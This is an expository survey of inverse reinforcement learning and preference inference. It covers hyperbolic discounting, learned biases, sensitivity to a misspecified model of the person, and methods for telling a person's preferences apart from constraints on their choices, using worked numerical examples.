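One remedy is to include the mistake in the behavioural model. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for time inconsistency, which means making a plan and later abandoning it. For example, someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. An ordinary discount factor shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each day of delay, so it cannot produce this switch.

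*Hyperbolic discounting* allows the switch. It divides a reward that lies $d$ steps in the future by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures impatience. If $k$ is 1 per day, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow by 100 to 55, but a month ahead the $110 wins by 3.44 to 3.23. The value of an action $d$ steps from now is then

$$Q_d(s,a) = \frac{R(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\left[Q_{d+1}(s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is what the agent expects to do there. A *naive* agent expects her later self to weigh the options as she does now, so she predicts $a'$ with a delay of $d+1$. A *sophisticated* agent knows that her later self will be drawn to whatever is close by then, so she predicts $a'$ with a delay of 0.

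Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference on a map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest way to the café, but stops at the further doughnut shop on the way and eats a doughnut. This is a poor plan whichever food she prefers, because she never reached the café and the other doughnut shop was nearer.

Here is an invented example of how a naive agent could end up there. The nearer doughnut shop is two steps from Alice's starting point, the further one three and the café five. A doughnut is worth 4, a meal at the café 11, and $k$ is 1. At the start, the café's discounted value is 11/6, or 1.83, and the nearest doughnut's is 4/3, or 1.33, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the second shop, the doughnut is worth 4 and the café, still two steps away, only 3.67, so she goes in. An observer who knew $k$ could infer that she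 values the café between two and three times as much as a doughnut. If she valued it less, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she valued it more, she would have walked on. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation. She takes a seven-step route to the café that avoids the second shop, because the café's discounted value by that route, 11/8, is still slightly more than the nearest doughnut's 4/3.

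The observer doesn't know in advance whether the agent discounts like Alice, discounts like Beth or doesn't discount at all, so Evans and colleagues infer the agent's type together with its rewards, beliefs, impatience and noise. They compute how probable each combination is given the observed path. This leaves two explanations for Alice's path: she is naive, or her choices are very noisy. If the noodle shop is shut, Beth's detour could also mean that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was shut.

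In another example, the agent eats at the doughnut shop on two trips and at the café on one. An observer using a model without time inconsistency would infer that she prefers doughnuts and that the café visit was noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. This is only slightly above one half, which seems appropriate after three meals, and it rises if the observer initially considers heavy noise unlikely.

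Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to judge explanations of Alice's and Beth's routes. The participants knew that the agent had accurate information, and they had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety, liking long walks or preferring doughnuts. The model's explanations of these routes are therefore much like people's, but routes drawn on a map cannot show whether people interpret each other correctly.

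Assuming a particular bias helps only if the agent has that bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. Psychologists call this underestimate the planning fallacy. An observer who instead attributed the student's behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine acting on this inference could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

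### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data instead of choosing one. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this is impossible without some assumption about how the person chooses. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb, and so have different biases, for different tasks. The assumption also can't rule out a person who reliably seeks what they hate.

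They therefore tried two additional assumptions. The first was that the observer already knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks. He can learn from those tasks how she plans, and then use this to infer her rewards in the others. The second was that her planning is close to optimal. The observer then learns the planner and the rewards together, but penalises planners that are far from optimal.

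Shah and colleagues represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Training adjusts the network until its policies match the demonstrator's if the rewards are known, or adjusts the rewards if the network is fixed. They tested this on simulated agents moving around a grid where a step sometimes went sideways. Some agents discounted hyperbolically. Overconfident agents underestimated the risk of slipping and took short paths past dangerous squares, while underconfident ones made long detours. Short-sighted agents went straight to a small nearby reward and never noticed a larger one further away.

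Learning the planner gave more accurate rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network only approximated a planner, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better overall than the learned one, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that observers would need an approach between learning everything from data and relying on known biases.

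This result partly reflects the network used, which was a 2016 design. A better network should lose less accuracy, but the assumptions are harder to improve on. An experimenter can know people's rewards in a laboratory game by paying them for points, but this only shows how they plan in such games.

### Mistakes that reveal preferences

Biases can also help the observer. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan describe a person near a hole who can try for either of two rewards, one above her and one below. If she is rational, she moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which one she prefers. If she is optimistic, she takes the risk and goes for the larger reward.

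Suppose the rewards are worth 4 and 1, falling in is worth −20, and the chance of falling in is 30 per cent. Going for the larger reward is then worth $0.7 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 20$, or −3.2, and the smaller is worth even less, so a rational person stays away from both. An optimist who puts the risk at 5 per cent expects 2.8 from the larger reward and slightly less than nothing from the smaller, so she goes for the larger. The observer learns more from the optimist because her choice shows which reward she prefers, while a rational person would stay away whichever she preferred.

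But he has to know that she is an optimist. If he thought she judged the risk correctly, he would have to conclude that the reward was worth more than 8.57 to her, or that she didn't much mind falling into the hole. Chan and colleagues compared many biases from psychology and found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, and that the errors shrink as the model improves.

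People who are still learning can be informative in a similar way. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example in which each of two actions can produce an apple or a banana. If the two fruits are equally likely whichever action a person takes, someone who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so her choices are no evidence of which fruit she prefers. A newcomer who doesn't know this and gets an apple from her first action tends to repeat the action if she prefers apples and to switch if she prefers bananas. Her first choice is uninformative, but whether she then repeats it or switches is evidence of her preference.

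Giles and Chan also built an environment with four reward functions that differed only by potential shaping. An experienced agent behaved identically under all four, so watching it never helped to distinguish them. But 500 demonstrations by a learner were enough to identify the true reward function when the noise scale was 0.2. The learner starts by valuing every action at zero, so an amount that shaping adds to all the actions in a situation affects her choices until she has tried them all.

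On a five-by-five grid with a hole and two rewards, the learner revealed more than the experienced agent when both chose noisily, but less when both chose precisely. The observer began with 25 equally likely reward functions. When he mistook one kind of agent for the other, 181 demonstrations raised the probability he gave the true function only slightly above the original 4 per cent. When he took a learner for an experienced agent, her earliest demonstrations misled him most, so there is good reason to let people practise before recording them. An observer who knew that the demonstrator was learning, but had the details of her learning rule wrong, still did well in most cases.

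### When a rough model is good enough

No behavioural model will be exactly right, so it matters how accurate one has to be. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who assumes the Boltzmann formula will still identify the agent's best policies if, in every situation, the agent takes its best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. This holds even if the agent's behaviour differs from the formula in every other way.

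Suppose that a woman spends 60 per cent of her evenings at the café, 30 per cent at the cinema and 10 per cent at home, and that she likes the café best but prefers home to the cinema. Perhaps friends keep talking her into films. A Boltzmann observer will correctly infer that she likes the café best, but will wrongly infer that she prefers the cinema to home. He will be wrong even about Helen's best action on Mondays, because her most frequent action then is the mistake.

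Assuming the wrong noise level does less harm, because it changes the size of the inferred rewards but not the ranking of policies. This holds only if the noise level is the same in every situation. If a person chooses more carelessly when tired, an observer who assumes a constant level can still find that person's best policies but may rank the others wrongly. Another of Skalse and Abate's theorems shows that inference that assumes perfect choice has no robustness to misspecification.

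These theorems divide reward functions into right and wrong ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the reward. They measure the model's error by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average, over the actions the person takes, of the natural logarithm of the action's true probability divided by its probability in the model. It is zero for a perfect model. If a person chooses between two options 80/20 and the model gives each option 50%, the error is 0.19.

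Under one condition, Hong and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the list of true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred list, and $D$ is the model's error averaged over the situations the person visits. If the model's error halves, so does the largest possible squared error in the parameters. The condition, *strong log-concavity*, requires the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, to curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $c$. This rules out an action that becomes less likely as some reward rises and then more likely again as that reward rises further. Many natural biases satisfy the condition, but Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

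For the two cafés with a noise scale of 1, $c$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ among the candidates, where $p$ is the probability of going to the better café. If preferences are no stronger than 80/20, $c$ is 0.16 and the squared error is at most 12.5 times $D$. If they can be as strong as 99/1, the bound rises to about 200 times $D$. The guarantee is weaker for strong preferences because someone who already goes to A nearly every time would behave much the same if she liked it even more.

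Hong and colleagues also bound $D$ when the mistake is in the discount factor or the transition dynamics, but these bounds are very loose. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and an assumed discount factor of 0.90 when the true one is 0.89, the upper bound on $D$ is 3.6. This is about nineteen times the error from predicting that the 80/20 chooser will pick each option half the time.

Their experiments gave much better results than this. On three small grids, an agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or carry on past lava to a goal worth more, and the observer had to infer how much more. Some agents underestimated how often they would slip, while others were short-sighted. In a lunar landing game, the observer had to infer the landing pad's location from the behaviour of pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with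 the error in the observer's model of the agent or pilot.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-perfect piloting would look for the pad in the wrong place. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, and mixed its behaviour with that of a near-perfect pilot in varying proportions to produce models of varying accuracy. Models closer to the players' behaviour gave more accurate estimates of the pad's location.

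### How a small error can become a large one

However, Hong and colleagues also prove that a very small error in the observer's model can change which reward function he infers. Suppose Helen can stay at the café for any length of time, and the observer has recorded a single stay of 41.37 minutes. His model of her is almost perfect but omits one quirk. If she has one particular reward function, the curve showing how likely she is to stay for each length of time has a tall, extremely narrow spike at 41.37 minutes. The spike contains almost none of the total probability, so leaving it out barely affects the model's accuracy. But the spike makes that reward function by far the best explanation of the recorded stay, and an observer who doesn't know about it will choose a different one.

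When actions can vary continuously, such a quirk exists for any record and any assumed model, however small the permitted error. It can make the squared error in the reward parameters exceed half the largest squared distance between any two candidates. Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice, and they are surely right, because someone would have to design the quirk after seeing the record. The quirk also violates the condition for their bound.

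Large errors can also occur when the person is less odd. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the slightest error in the discount factor can be enough, provided that the agent's actions affect what happens next. The inferred and true reward functions can then be about 0.5 apart on the paper's scale from 0 to 1, so they rank policies in almost unrelated ways.

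Their explanation uses three places, which can be pictured as a woman's work, a market and her home. She can walk straight home or go by way of the market. She takes the market route 73 per cent of the time, so with a noise scale of 1, that route is worth 1 more to her than the direct one. Her actual reward is 1 for walking to the market and 0 for every other step. Her discount factor is 0.90, but the observer thinks it is 0.91. One reward function that fits the observer's record of her choices gives −181 for walking to the market, 200 for walking home from it and 0 for going straight home, because $-181 + 0.91 \times 200 = 1$. With her real discount factor, the same rewards make the market route worth $-181 + 180 = -1$, which implies that she would rather go straight home.

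If the observer keeps using 0.91 in all his calculations, he will still recommend the market, because the error in his discount factor and the error in his rewards cancel. His recommendation can be wrong if he later corrects the discount factor but keeps the rewards, or if he uses those rewards for a journey with different delays. The error also grows with the size of the rewards. Here the comparison shifts by 0.01 times 200, or 2. If he knew that no reward was larger than 10, the same mistake could shift it by at most 0.1. But real uncertainty about discounting is much greater than 0.01. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

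Errors in the observer's model of the transition dynamics have a similar effect. Suppose boarding a bus is worth 2 to a passenger whether she sits or stands. The observer believes a seat is free half the time, but the true figure is 51 per cent. Rewards of −198 for sitting and 202 for standing average 2 under his belief, so they fit her behaviour. Under the true figure they average −2, and she appears to dislike boarding the bus. He could rule out these rewards by assuming that her reward for boarding doesn't depend on whether she gets a seat, but for many passengers that assumption would be false.

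A third theorem covers any error that slightly changes the predicted behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model's predicted behaviour varies smoothly with the rewards, as it does in the Boltzmann model, the model cannot guarantee a good inference after even a tiny change in the observed policy. This matters even when the model is correct, because an observer with a limited record can only estimate the policy.

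Part of the proof relies on rewards close to zero. Someone who prefers A to B by 0.001 behaves almost exactly like someone who prefers B to A by 0.001, so a tiny error can reverse the inferred ranking. Skalse and Abate concede that this case is not very worrying by itself. A helper who confused the two people would do almost no harm to either, but the paper's distance measure ignores the size of the rewards and counts the mistake as the worst possible.

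Requiring the rewards to have a fixed overall size doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem also covers that case. For example, a person may get 100 from every option and an extra 0.001 from A. Her rewards are large, but the 100 she gets from every option doesn't affect her choice, and she may still be nearly indifferent between A and B. To exclude such cases, the observer needs to know that she cares about the differences between her options.

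### Weighing the theorems against the experiments

The experiments and the worst-case theorems don't contradict each other, because they cover very different sets of reward functions. Hong and colleagues gave the observer everything about the reward except one number, such as the position of the landing pad, and assumed that only one value of the parameters would fit the data best. An observer inferring only one number cannot arrive at −181 for one step and 200 for the next. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, and a single bad pair rules out a guarantee even if almost all the others are harmless.

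The two groups also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate object that two sets of reward parameters can be close together yet rank policies in opposite ways, or far apart yet rank them identically. Hong and colleagues accept that some environments will magnify a small disagreement between reward functions, and that they can't bound the loss from acting on a reward without knowing where it will be used.

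A small modelling error will therefore probably do little harm in a narrow task where the observer knows roughly what the person wants. The experiments don't support the same confidence about a person's preferences in general, because the observer would have to infer very many numbers. Skalse and Abate describe a weaker guarantee. If the true reward function is 95 per cent likely to be simple, and the observer's method chooses a simple one whenever it can, then a guarantee that covers all simple reward functions will hold with at least 95 per cent probability. The observer still has to justify the 95 per cent figure. The weaker guarantee also doesn't help with errors as large as Helen's, which a better model of her memory would have to correct.

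### Demonstrators with different blind spots

Some recent work learns from several imperfect people instead of trying to model one person better. If each person makes different mistakes, comparing their behaviour may show which actions are mistakes. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) estimate each person's expertise while inferring the reward. Kim and colleagues object that methods that maximise the probability of the observed behaviour tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, even if most of them are making the same mistake.

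Kim and colleagues tested their method, which keeps every reward function that fits the demonstrators' stated limits, on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the journey to a goal. Each demonstrator knew about a different portal and ignored the rest, so with all 20 demonstrators, each portal was used by one and ignored by the other 19. The researchers scored each method by how far the truly best route fell short of the best possible under the inferred rewards, so zero was ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the score for a maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, while the score for their method improved from 0.389 to 0.043.

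In a second test, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one of five calculation tools and made meaningless calls in place of the other four. The maximum-entropy method preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one only 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, because it had learned to prefer the demonstrators' common mistakes. Their own method chose correctly 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five.

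From the reward functions that remain, Kim and colleagues choose the one that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a policy known to be worse, such as acting at random. This rules out a reward function that rates every behaviour equally. When nobody knows how far short of optimal the demonstrators might fall, they suggest starting with loose limits on the shortfall and tightening them while monitoring performance. That requires an independent way to tell good performance from bad, which an observer who doesn't know what people want may not have.

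In the grid test, the researchers knew that the demonstrators ignored the portals because they did not know about them. The demonstrators would have taken the same routes if the portals had been locked or if they had disliked using them. An observer of real people also has to work out which options they had, and Freedman and colleagues have shown that a mistake about this can ruin the inference.

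## Telling preferences from constraints

Nora visits her sister every afternoon. The walk takes ten minutes through a park, but she always goes by the road, which takes twelve. Perhaps she dislikes the park about as much as three extra minutes of walking. Or the council may have banned her from it. A ban, like a locked gate, is a *constraint*, a limit on what an agent can or may do.

Going round adds only two minutes to her walk, so she does it whether she dislikes the park or has to keep out of it. Suppose roadworks lengthen the detour to ten minutes. If she merely dislikes the park, she will cut through it, because ten minutes of extra walking bothers her more than the park does. If the council has banned her and she obeys, she will still go round. In general, people act against a preference when following it has large enough drawbacks, but they keep to a strict constraint whatever the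 drawbacks.

If Nora is sometimes careless, her slips are evidence too, since someone who merely dislikes the park will occasionally walk through it. But slips are rare if she is careful. Suppose she would walk up to three extra minutes to avoid the park, and her choices have a Boltzmann noise scale of 12 seconds. She will then take a two-minute detour 99.3 per cent of the time, so an observer would need to see about a hundred walks without a slip just to double the odds of a ban. Seeing what she does once when the detour takes ten minutes would be enough to distinguish these two explanations.

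The test can rule out a strict constraint, but it can't establish one. If Nora goes round despite the roadworks, she may just dislike the park by more than ten minutes of walking. Observing longer detours helps only up to a point. Suppose that seeing her sister is worth 40 minutes of walking, and the route through the park takes ten. If Nora dislikes the park by more than 30 minutes, she will stay at home rather than enter it when the detour takes more than 40 minutes. She would also stay at home if she were banned from the park. No number of these visits can distinguish a very strong dislike from a ban, though an urgent trip to hospital might.

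Most real bans can be outweighed, since almost anyone would run through a park they were forbidden to enter to reach an injured child. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish *hard* constraints, which allow no avoidable violation, from *soft* ones, which allow some violations as long as the average stays within a set limit.

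### Inferring a ban when the goal is known

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* assumes the reward function is known and infers the constraints. Liu, Xu and colleagues explain that many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour, so researchers fix the rewards to make the problem manageable. They then look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the observed behaviour.

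Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If $C$ is a set of constraints and $\xi_1, \ldots, \xi_N$ are the recorded routes, all of which obey $C$, the probability of the record is

$$P(\xi_1, \ldots, \xi_N \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{R(\xi_i)}}{Z(C)}$$

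where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\xi)}$ over every route that $C$ allows. If a recorded route breaks $C$, the probability is zero. Forbidding a route that nobody took makes $Z(C)$ smaller and the record more probable, and the effect is largest for routes that looked most attractive. The observer is therefore searching for things that Nora should have done often and never did.

Suppose he has seen Nora walk ten times, always by the road, and knows of a third route along a canal that takes 15 minutes. The reward is minus the number of minutes, and the noise scale is now one minute. If every route is open, he would expect Nora to take the park 88 per cent of the time, the road 12 per cent and the canal 0.6 per cent. If he adds a constraint that rules out the park, the predicted share for the road rises to 95 per cent, and the ten walks become about a billion times more probable.

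Forbidding the canal too would make the record a further 1.6 times more probable, although she already has an obvious reason to avoid the canal, which is the longest route. An observer who only maximised this probability would forbid everything he had not seen her do. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, starting with the most useful, and stop when the next one barely improves the fit, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the record and the prediction. Forbidding the park reduces the divergence from 2.13 to 0.05. Forbidding the canal could reduce it by only another 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.1 used in their experiments, so the search stops at the park. Adding constraints one by one can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the chosen set rules out at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best set of the same size.

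They also tried the method on people. They learned a reward function from people crossing an empty floor, then recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle in the middle of it. The method detected the obstacle, but missed some of the squares it covered and marked three empty ones. This is a good design, because the researchers learned what people wanted before the constraint appeared. An observer who had seen Nora walk through the park until last March would have the same advantage.

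Without such a history, the method does not distinguish bans from dislikes. Nora's ten walks would have a probability of 0.62 if she were banned from the park, and 0.52 if she disliked it enough to walk up to six extra minutes to avoid it. The observer never considers a dislike, because he has assumed that she cares only about minutes. If she did dislike the park, and roadworks made the road and the canal path each take ten minutes longer than the park, he would wrongly predict that she would still avoid it.

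*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to problems with too many situations to check one by one. In its example, a traveller earns reward for getting close to a goal and can cross by either of two bridges. A lion sits on the lower bridge, but the simulator where the robot trains doesn't include it. The expert takes the longer way over the upper bridge, and the robot should work out from this that something is wrong with the lower one.

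A neural network estimates how permissible each action is in each situation. The robot first learns the best policy that respects the network's current estimates. At the start, it goes straight over the lower bridge. The researchers then compare its routes with the expert's and lower the network's estimates for steps the robot takes but the expert avoids. These two stages alternate until the robot's routes match the expert's. An extra term in the training objective favours permitting actions, which keeps the set of constraints small.

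The expert avoids the lion because she does not want to be eaten, not because a rule forbids going near it. The lion counts as a constraint only because the stated reward function left it out. This method finds whatever the expert took into account and the designer forgot, which may be a law, a danger or a taste. Knowing what the expert avoids may be enough for a robot that has to cross the river.

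### How well the methods work

Nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey, so researchers cannot use real driving records to check whether a method has found the right ones. For *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) therefore built known constraints into simulated tasks. In five of the tasks, simulated robots must not go past a certain point. Two more take place on a highway reconstructed from recorded German traffic, where the car must stay below 40 metres per second in one task and keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles in the other. The researchers trained expert agents with access to these limits, then gave the agents' demonstrations, but not the limits, to four inference methods.

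The adversarial method subtracts a learned penalty from the reward. The classifier method learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's own. The maximum-entropy method is Anwar and colleagues'. The Bayesian method, which Liu, Luo and colleagues introduced, keeps a range of candidate constraints, samples from them, and makes the robot satisfy the sampled ones. The table gives the percentage of test runs in which the trained robot or car broke the hidden limit.

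| Task | Adversarial | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Highway, speed | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Highway, distance | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

No method was best throughout. The adversarial method looks good on the highway, but it drove so badly there that it earned far less reward than the others. The Bayesian method had the best overall balance of reward and safety, but broke the pendulum's limit in 39 per cent of runs. These limits are simple and each method knew the task reward, so the results are not encouraging for harder cases.

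The methods also depend on demonstrators obeying the rules. Under Scobee and Sastry's formula, a single demonstrated walk through the park would permanently rule out any ban on entering it. Liu, Luo and colleagues corrupted the half-cheetah demonstrations so that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of them broke the limit at some point. The trained robots broke the limit more often as that share rose. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, but its performance also fell sharply at 80 per cent.

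The benchmark scores the robot's behaviour rather than the constraint it has inferred. An observer who wrongly concluded that the council had banned Nora from the park and the canal would still guide her perfectly to her sister's. His mistake would show only when she needed to go somewhere along the canal.

### When a constraint hides a preference

Even an observer who knows the constraint exactly may be unable to recover the reward function. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example with two actions, one of which the agent may take at most three-quarters of the time. Suppose Nora likes the park after all, and the council gives her a pass for up to three-quarters of her walks. Suppose also that the noise scale is 1 and that a walk through the park is worth 2 more to her than a walk by the road.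 She would take the park 88 per cent of the time if she were free to choose, but with the pass she takes it exactly 75 per cent of the time.

An observer who ignored the limit would calculate that the park is worth $\ln(0.75/0.25)$, or 1.10, more to her than the road, but one who knows about it can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10. If the difference were 5 instead of 2, she would still use the park on 75 per cent of her walks, because the pass allows no more. If the council then lifted the limit, she would use the park on 99 per cent of her walks instead of 88 per cent.

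Her behaviour could range from never using the park to always using it. Her liking for the park moves her towards always using it, while the randomness in her choices moves her back towards the middle of the range. If these two effects balance before she reaches the limit, how often she uses the park shows how strong her liking is. Once she reaches the limit, a stronger liking doesn't change her behaviour, so the observer can't tell how strong it is.

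A larger problem has many such walls, and the agent may be against several at once. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's general result adds one term to the set of reward functions that fit an unconstrained agent's behaviour:

$$R(s,a) = \sigma \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + \sum_i \xi_i\, c_i(s,a)$$

The terms containing $v$ are the potential shaping terms. In the last term, $c_i(s,a)$ is the amount of limit $i$ that an action uses up, and $\xi_i$ can be any nonnegative number if the agent is at that limit but must be zero if she is below it. A constraint that doesn't affect her behaviour therefore adds no ambiguity to the inference. An *active* constraint, which is one she is up against, leaves more reward functions that could explain her behaviour than potential shaping alone would. For example, if she uses the park as much as the council allows, the observer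 learns a lower bound on how much she likes it, but if the council bans its use completely, he learns nothing about this.

Outside knowledge can also help. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid of 36 squares, two of which carried a reward, with limits on how much time the agent could spend in two areas. They inferred rewards from the expert's exact behaviour and then lifted the limits. When they accounted for the limits and used the knowledge that only edge squares could carry rewards, they recovered the reward function almost perfectly, and the resulting policy lost essentially nothing. When they ignored the limits and allowed any square to carry a reward, the loss was only 0.01 under the limits but 0.59 without them. (The rewarded squares were worth 0.5 per step.) The inferred reward function had reproduced the old behaviour by wrongly penalising the areas that the expert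 had to avoid.

### Treating a constraint as a penalty

An invented dislike is a tempting explanation because it can reproduce a constraint's effect exactly. A penalty of 0.90 for each walk through the park would reduce Nora's preference for the park from 2 to 1.10, and she would walk through it 75 per cent of the time even with no limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under mild conditions, such a set of penalties exists whenever the agent's choices include the right kind of randomness.

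Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that special methods for constraints are therefore often unnecessary. These methods usually have three nested searches. The outermost looks for a cost for each action, the middle one finds how heavily to weight the costs so that the agent respects the limit, and the innermost finds the best policy. If the outermost search can also try any multiple of the costs, it can set the weight itself, which makes the middle search redundant and leaves ordinary IRL. The robot still receives the task reward and learns only the penalty to subtract from it.

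On the five robot tasks from Liu, Luo and colleagues' benchmark, Hugessen and colleagues' basic version broke the limits less often than the maximum-entropy constraint method and collected at least as much reward. With three technical improvements, it collected significantly more reward and coped about as well with demonstrators who broke the rules. The most useful improvement pushes the penalty towards zero on steps that the expert took. But results varied widely between runs, and the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, which may explain some of the difference. Hugessen and colleagues conclude only that ordinary IRL can compete.

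*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that inferring a reward function without a constraint can also fail completely. Suppose that Nora chooses perfectly, likes the park and has the pass, so she goes through the park on exactly three-quarters of her walks, the most she is allowed. An observer using this method has to conclude that she is indifferent between the park and the road, because otherwise she would always choose the same one. A robot that acted on this conclusion could send her through the park every day, which would break the limit.

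There may also be no single penalty that works for all her errands, even if the observer knows what the park is worth to her on each one. If it is worth 2 on the way to her sister's and 5 on the way to work, and the limit applies separately to each journey, a penalty of 2 would make her indifferent on the first journey but not on the second.

The two results are more compatible than they seem. Most of the limits in the benchmark are outright bans on crossing a line, and any penalty larger than what the robot could gain by breaking a ban will enforce it. A quota like Nora's pass requires either a penalty of exactly the right size or a constraint.

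Even a penalty that enforces a ban may stop working when the task changes. A three-minute penalty keeps a robot out of the park when the detour takes two minutes, but not when it takes ten. In Lindner and colleagues' driving simulator, ordinary IRL mostly avoided crashes but violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. It broke the rules substantially more often when the researchers transferred the learned penalty to a new task, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. Hugessen and colleagues propose transferring the penalty as a constraint and recalculating its weight for each new task.

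### Watching several tasks

Watching an agent pursue several goals can show which of its habits belong to one task and which it keeps in all of them. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) gives the example of a car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Its method looks for constraints that forbid highly rewarding behaviour the expert could have chosen but did not. With demonstrations of only one task, this usually leads to forbidding everything the expert did not do, but demonstrations of several tasks allow a more precise set of constraints.

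Suppose that Nora also walks to the station, and that the canal is the quickest way there. If she takes it, the observer learns that the canal is not forbidden, and that she avoids it on the way to her sister's because it takes too long. If she still goes round the park on the way to the station, a ban looks more likely, but a dislike could also affect all her journeys. More journeys help to distinguish a ban from a dislike if the time needed to avoid the park varies between them. Five errands with a two-minute detour are no more informative than one, but an errand with a 25-minute detour is much more informative.

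Lindner and colleagues' method learns from several tasks without needing to know their rewards. If two policies stay within the limits, so does any mixture of them. If one neighbour stays within the rules while using the park on a fifth of her walks, and another does so while using it on three-fifths, the robot can safely use it on any share of its walks between those. The robot then chooses the mixture that works best for its own task. In their driving tests, the car learned from vehicles turning left and right and then had to go straight on. It stayed within the limits, but when it could not find a suitable policy, it stood still before the junction.

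The method assumes that every demonstration is safe and that the observer knows which features the limits concern. It treats behaviour outside the demonstrated range as possibly forbidden, even if everyone avoided it out of taste. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies would be guaranteed safe, so this caution is reasonable for a robot, but it makes the method a poor way to find out what people like.

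A learned constraint can also depend on the conditions in which the demonstrator was acting. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods learn to forbid both failures and situations from which failure has become unavoidable. For example, if there is a pond at the bottom of an icy slope, a careful person avoids the slope as well as the pond. An observer who learned a constraint from her behaviour in January would still forbid the slope in July, when it was safe. A possible remedy is to learn a constraint under each set of conditions and keep only what the constraints have in common, which in this example is the pond.

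### Options the agent did not have, or did not notice

All these comparisons need a list of what the agent could have done. If the observer has the wrong list, his inference can go wrong even when he understands perfectly how she chooses. Suppose Nora values a walk through the park at 2 more than a walk by the road, but the park gate is locked, so she always walks by the road. The observer thinks the gate is open. At first he considers it equally likely that she prefers the park by 2 or the road by 2. With a noise scale of 1, each walk by the road multiplies the odds that she prefers the road by $e^2$, or about 7.4. After ten walks, he gives odds of nearly 500 million to one that she prefers the road.

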